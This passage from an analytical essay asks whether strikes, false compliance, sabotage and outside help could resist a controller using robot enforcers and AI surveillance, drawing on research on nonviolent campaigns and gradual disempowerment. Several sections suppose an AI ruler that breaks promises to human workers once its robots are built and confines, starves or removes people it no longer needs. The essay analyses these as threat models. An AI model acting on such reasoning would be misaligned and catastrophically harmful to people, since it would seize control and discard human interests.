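|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth argues that unarmed campaigns attract more people, and more kinds of people, so they are more likely to win over the soldiers, officials and business owners on whom the government depends. People may also choose unarmed methods where the government already looks weak, which would exaggerate their advantage. Chenoweth reports that the advantage remains after accounting for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength, but this is only a partial answer because nobody can measure everything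 the organisers knew about their chances. About 40 percent of the "unarmed" campaigns also had a violent fringe.

The figures are less encouraging for an occupied population than the table suggests. In their 2011 book, Chenoweth and Stephan found that unarmed campaigns had a large advantage over armed ones against domestic regimes, but only a slight one when the goal was territorial, such as ending an occupation. Foreign soldiers have fewer ties to the local population, and their government can often manage without that population's votes or work.

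Unarmed campaigns have also become less successful, winning 65 percent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 percent from 2010 to 2019. Armed campaigns did even worse, at 8 percent. In a 2022 article, Chenoweth found that success rates for unarmed campaigns were at their lowest in more than a century. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, the web page of Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, reports that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated about 90 percent of the time since 2010. That figure is hard to reconcile with a success rate of about a third unless it covers a narrower set of movements or defines success more strictly. A stricter definition is plausible, because a movement can remove a dictator without achieving democracy. Campaigns still win sometimes, as they recently did in South Korea, Guatemala and Bangladesh, according to the Ash Center's *Countering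 Autocratization*.

In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the declining success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent since 2010. Organisers relied more on street demonstrations, which social media made easy to arrange, and less on strikes, which do more economic damage. Planning online also made organisers easier to watch. More than half of the campaigns of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third, and this tends to bring harsher repression and reduce sympathy for the movement.

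Other explanations put more weight on governments. Race Maksimovic (2026), in *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, argues that regimes have adapted their repression and that the theory of nonviolent struggle is out of date rather than wrong. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, says that governments have become better at identifying dissidents and stopping them early. Protests that are prevented from forming cannot persuade soldiers to change sides. Larger-scale killing does not seem to be the reason. Peace Science Digest, summarising earlier work by Chenoweth, reports that mass killings of unarmed campaigners had become less frequent, although 92 percent of unarmed campaigns after 2007 met some lethal violence, compared with 80 percent before.

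The movements' own habits cannot explain everything, because armed rebellions, which don't depend on demonstrations, have also been losing effectiveness since the 1970s. By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to a decline in defections, especially by security forces. Governments had purged officers of doubtful loyalty, trained others to resist appeals from the crowd, or brought in foreign forces. Saudi Arabia, for example, sent troops to Bahrain, where an uprising failed even though it had mobilised more than 3.5 percent of the population. Chenoweth had once found that movements of that size almost always succeeded.

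Machine enforcers would complete this trend. When Serbs converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that President Slobodan Milošević leave office, police ignored an order to fire. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Robots would have no friends or relatives there, so a large crowd could no longer win by making the enforcers hesitate. It could win only by harming the controller's interests or by persuading any people the controller still relied on.

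### Withheld labour

The theory behind most unarmed resistance comes from the American political scientist Gene Sharp. As Cebul summarises it, every political system rests on relationships that need people's routine acceptance, and people can withdraw it. Robots would make a controller independent of human police, but it might still need technicians, dockers and farmers. The cost of a strike to the controller is roughly

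(*V* − *V*₀) × *T*

where *V* is the yearly value of what it gets while people work, *V*₀ is what it would get from machines alone, and *T* is how many years the strike lasts. A strike ends when the strikers run out of food and money or when the controller has replaced them, whichever comes first. In the Ruhr, the strikers held out as long as the German government could pay them in money that was worth something.

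Suppose *V* is €100 billion a year and the strike lasts six months. If machines alone could produce €20 billion a year, the controller loses €40 billion. If they could produce €95 billion, the same strike costs the controller only €2.5 billion, though it takes as much courage and causes the strikers as much hardship.

The share of jobs that machines do is a poor guide to *V*₀. If robots did 95 percent of the work in a chip factory but only fifty human technicians could repair its most delicate equipment, the factory might stop soon after those fifty stayed home. Hospital workers in Hong Kong had this kind of leverage in February 2020, when they went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government closed all but three checkpoints. People could therefore keep some leverage until late in automation, but fewer and fewer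 of them would have it, and the controller would know whom to replace next.

Surveillance helps a controller find the organisers of a strike more than it helps end the strike. Software that reads messages could identify the organisers before anyone stopped work. Strikers are already easy to identify by their absence, and an AI could cut off their pay and rations without a clerk. But imprisoned technicians can't repair machines, so the controller has to frighten or bribe people into returning. Liberman's evidence from occupied Europe suggests that this often works in factories and mines. Gartzke thinks knowledge work is an exception because governments can't take it by force and must pay for it. That exception may not last, because research and programming are among the jobs that AI is taking over fastest.

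### False compliance

People who cannot risk a strike can do their jobs badly instead. The political scientist James C. Scott described this in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), a study of a Malaysian village where he had lived. Poor farmers there avoided open defiance, but they worked slowly, pretended not to understand and complied only in appearance. They owed an Islamic tithe on their rice, and many understated their harvest or handed over wet or dirty grain. Nobody had to organise this, so there was no leader to arrest, and an official who looked at any one farm saw only a poor payment.

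False compliance works against a controller that needs honest effort or honest information and cannot check what it gets. Surveillance greatly weakens it where output is easy to measure. A sensor can weigh a sack of rice and detect water in it, and a camera can count how many boxes a packer fills in an hour. Judgment is harder to check, as when an engineer says that a fault in a turbine will take three days to find when it would take one. An AI that knew turbines well enough to catch the lie could probably diagnose the fault itself, and would then need the engineer only for the manual work. Manual workers would have less room to cheat, because a controller could use cameras to detect bad welds long before it had robots that could weld well.

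Residents can also mislead the controller about one another, for example by lending each other phones or denouncing harmless neighbours. This adds to the false alarms, which already made up nine-tenths of all alarms in the example of a very accurate surveillance system. For each false alarm, the controller either punishes someone who obeyed or uses some of the AI's time to check. These tricks leave traces that an AI could find by comparing many records. They would still be more useful against a controller that wanted to punish selectively than against one that didn't care whom it punished.

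### Sabotage, hacking and outside help

People can sabotage an occupier that doesn't need their work, as long as it needs something they can reach. A robot garrison depends on power stations, factories, computers and the routes between them, and no occupier can guard all of these equally well. Sabotage does the most damage where one site supplies all the others. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos sent from Britain blew up equipment at the Vemork plant, Germany's main source of heavy water for nuclear research. Germany repaired the plant within a few months, but with spare equipment and several suppliers it would have lost less.

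Surveillance protects remote sites better than crowded ones. A controller can ban everyone from the land around a power line, so a sensor there doesn't have to distinguish friend from enemy. The same was true on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, where nearly every truck was carrying supplies for the North Vietnamese. The method fails at a factory with human staff, where the saboteur has a pass and a reason to be beside the machine. Each job that a robot takes over therefore removes both a possible striker and a possible saboteur.

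A cyberattack could affect many more robots than a bomb, because identical robots might share the same flaw. It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will have the advantage once both use AI. An attacker needs only one serious flaw and a defender has to find them all, but the defender can inspect its own code and disconnect its most important systems. Human hackers would have to work on computers, which are easier to monitor than anything else they own. They would probably need their own AI to fight one that had already beaten the world's armies.

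That makes outside help more important. Lyall and Wilson found that armies were more likely to lose to insurgents who had foreign support. Chenoweth notes that the United States and the Soviet Union armed and paid dozens of rebel groups during the Cold War, and that this support fell sharply after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Rebels also need somewhere beyond the occupier's reach to train and store weapons. If one AI ruled the whole world, they would have no such place and no foreign government to support them.

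If several AI systems or states with robot armies shared the world, each might help the others' subjects as an easy way to weaken a rival. Surveillance makes smuggling riskier, but a rival could also send software, money or warnings. But the help would last only as long as it suited the helper. Governments also help each other against rebels, as Saudi Arabia did in Bahrain, and two AI systems might find it easier to divide the territory between them. A population with a powerful ally might also end up under that ally's control.

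### Can robots hold a mine against the people around it?

Some people who write about AI and war expect governments to need popular support less and less. In their view, a state can ignore protests if its robots can secure mines and factories and build more robots from their output. Others answer that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the robots' owner is willing to kill or expel that population. They also think conquerors can draw little power from a modern economy whose people reject their authority.

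The sceptics add that it rarely makes sense to fight over a resource that the defenders can destroy. A state that wants ore can threaten an invasion and settle for a good price, which leaves both sides better off than an occupation would. Their opponents reply that much depends on whether mining and manufacturing still need many people. They also point out that attackers can now achieve many of their aims without occupying anything, for example by destroying an enemy's missile factories from the air.

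A rough calculation supports the first view for a single mine. Suppose the mine produces $5 billion of metal a year and has a 40-kilometre boundary and a 300-kilometre railway to the coast. Guarding both with 20 robots or drones per kilometre would take 6,800 machines, which would cost $68 million a year at $10,000 each per year. At the same rate, governing the region's two million people with 20 machines per 1,000 people would cost $400 million a year. The machines guarding the mine would not have to stop every attack. If attackers shut the mine for one month a year, the controller would lose about $400 million, or 8 percent of the output. A breach of the Gaza fence did Israel far more harm because people lived behind it.

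The calculation looks worse for an industry, which needs many sites in a row. If a robot factory depended on ten of them, each closed for a different, random month of the year, and kept no stocks, all ten would be working only

(11/12)^10 ≈ 0.42

or 42 percent of the time. Stockpiles and duplicate sites would raise that, at a price. So a hostile population could do serious damage to an industrial economy spread among its towns, and much less to a few isolated mines with robot crews.

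The sceptics say that an occupier must win consent *unless* it is willing to kill or expel people, and neither calculation removes that exception. Many past occupiers were willing, but often held back because they wanted workers and taxpayers. At Kherson, drones have already emptied parts of the riverside suburbs without soldiers entering. For a controller that wants only the ore, the cheapest way to protect the railway could be to drive everyone away from it. So even if the sceptics are right that robots cannot make a hostile population safe to live beside, the population may be no better off.

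### When nobody's work is needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that human institutions serve people largely because they need people. States need citizens to work, pay taxes, obey most laws and fight. Historically, this gave governments a reason to provide schools, protect rights and share power. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces. The paper suggests that this dependence may give citizens more influence over a state than elections do, though elections are more visible.

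"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose power without a war or a conspiracy. Companies and governments adopt AI because it is cheaper and their competitors are adopting it. As AI takes over more work, a larger share of tax revenue comes from its output and a smaller share from wages, while machines replace police and soldiers. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but can no longer steer the economy or the state. In the worse one, they cannot afford necessities because AI systems can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Gartzke reached a similar conclusion by considering military automation. He thinks democracy spread partly because repressing a large population was expensive and the owners of industry needed its labour, and that automation could reverse both conditions.

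Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as evidence. These governments are funded mainly by oil or similar income. Since they depend less on taxes, they can be more independent of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway, though, remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. Several Gulf monarchies also provide their citizens with free health care and secure jobs, although they hardly need tax revenue from them. But the Gulf rulers are human, live among their subjects and can lose power to them, so their generosity is weak evidence of how an AI with robot guards would treat people.

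Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. Plantation owners in the Americas depended completely on enslaved people and treated them with extreme cruelty. Dependence gives a controller a reason to keep people alive, but it gives those people leverage only if they can refuse to work without losing more than they gain. Where owners could punish refusal brutally and replace those who died, enslaved people mostly lacked that leverage.

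Full replacement may also take longer than such accounts imply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their power. If mass unemployment or political conflict interrupted construction of chip factories and power stations, people would be needed for longer. An AI that had just won a war would also need human workers for the years it took to build its robots.

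While an AI still needed human workers, people could bargain with it, but they might not be able to hold it to the bargain. Gartzke describes this as a commitment problem, in which a rising power can accept terms while it is weak and demand better ones once it is strong. An AI might promise food, land and safety to workers who helped build its robots. Once the robots were finished, the workers would have nothing left to withhold. People who foresaw this would do better to strike early, while a strike could still hurt the AI, but they would also have the most to lose then and the least proof that the promise was false.

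The cost formula gives the controller's side of the decision. If *Y* is the yearly value of what people provide, its gain from governing them is

*Y* − (*P* × *d* × *w* + *A* + *L*)

In the invented country, the terms in brackets came to €24 billion with a dense human garrison and €7.7 billion with a robot one. If the people provide €30 billion a year (*Y*), replacing the human garrison with robots raises the controller's gain from €6 billion to €22.3 billion. If robots can also do all the people's work, *Y* falls to zero. Governing the people then loses the controller €7.7 billion a year, however obedient they are, and cheaper enforcers can only reduce that loss.

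An AI in that position might leave people alone, confine them to land it did not want, or remove them. Leaving them alone would take the fewest resources only if people could not threaten the AI and it had no use for the land they occupied. Farming alone uses nearly half of the world's habitable land, and an AI that took that land for solar panels, or the water for cooling, could starve people without intending to harm them.

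An AI that needed few resources to watch everyone would have less reason to fear a rebellion, and so less reason to kill people to prevent one. But it would still be using money, land and energy to support people who gave it nothing in return. Easy control would not itself justify that, so the AI would have to care about them or have some other reason to keep them alive.
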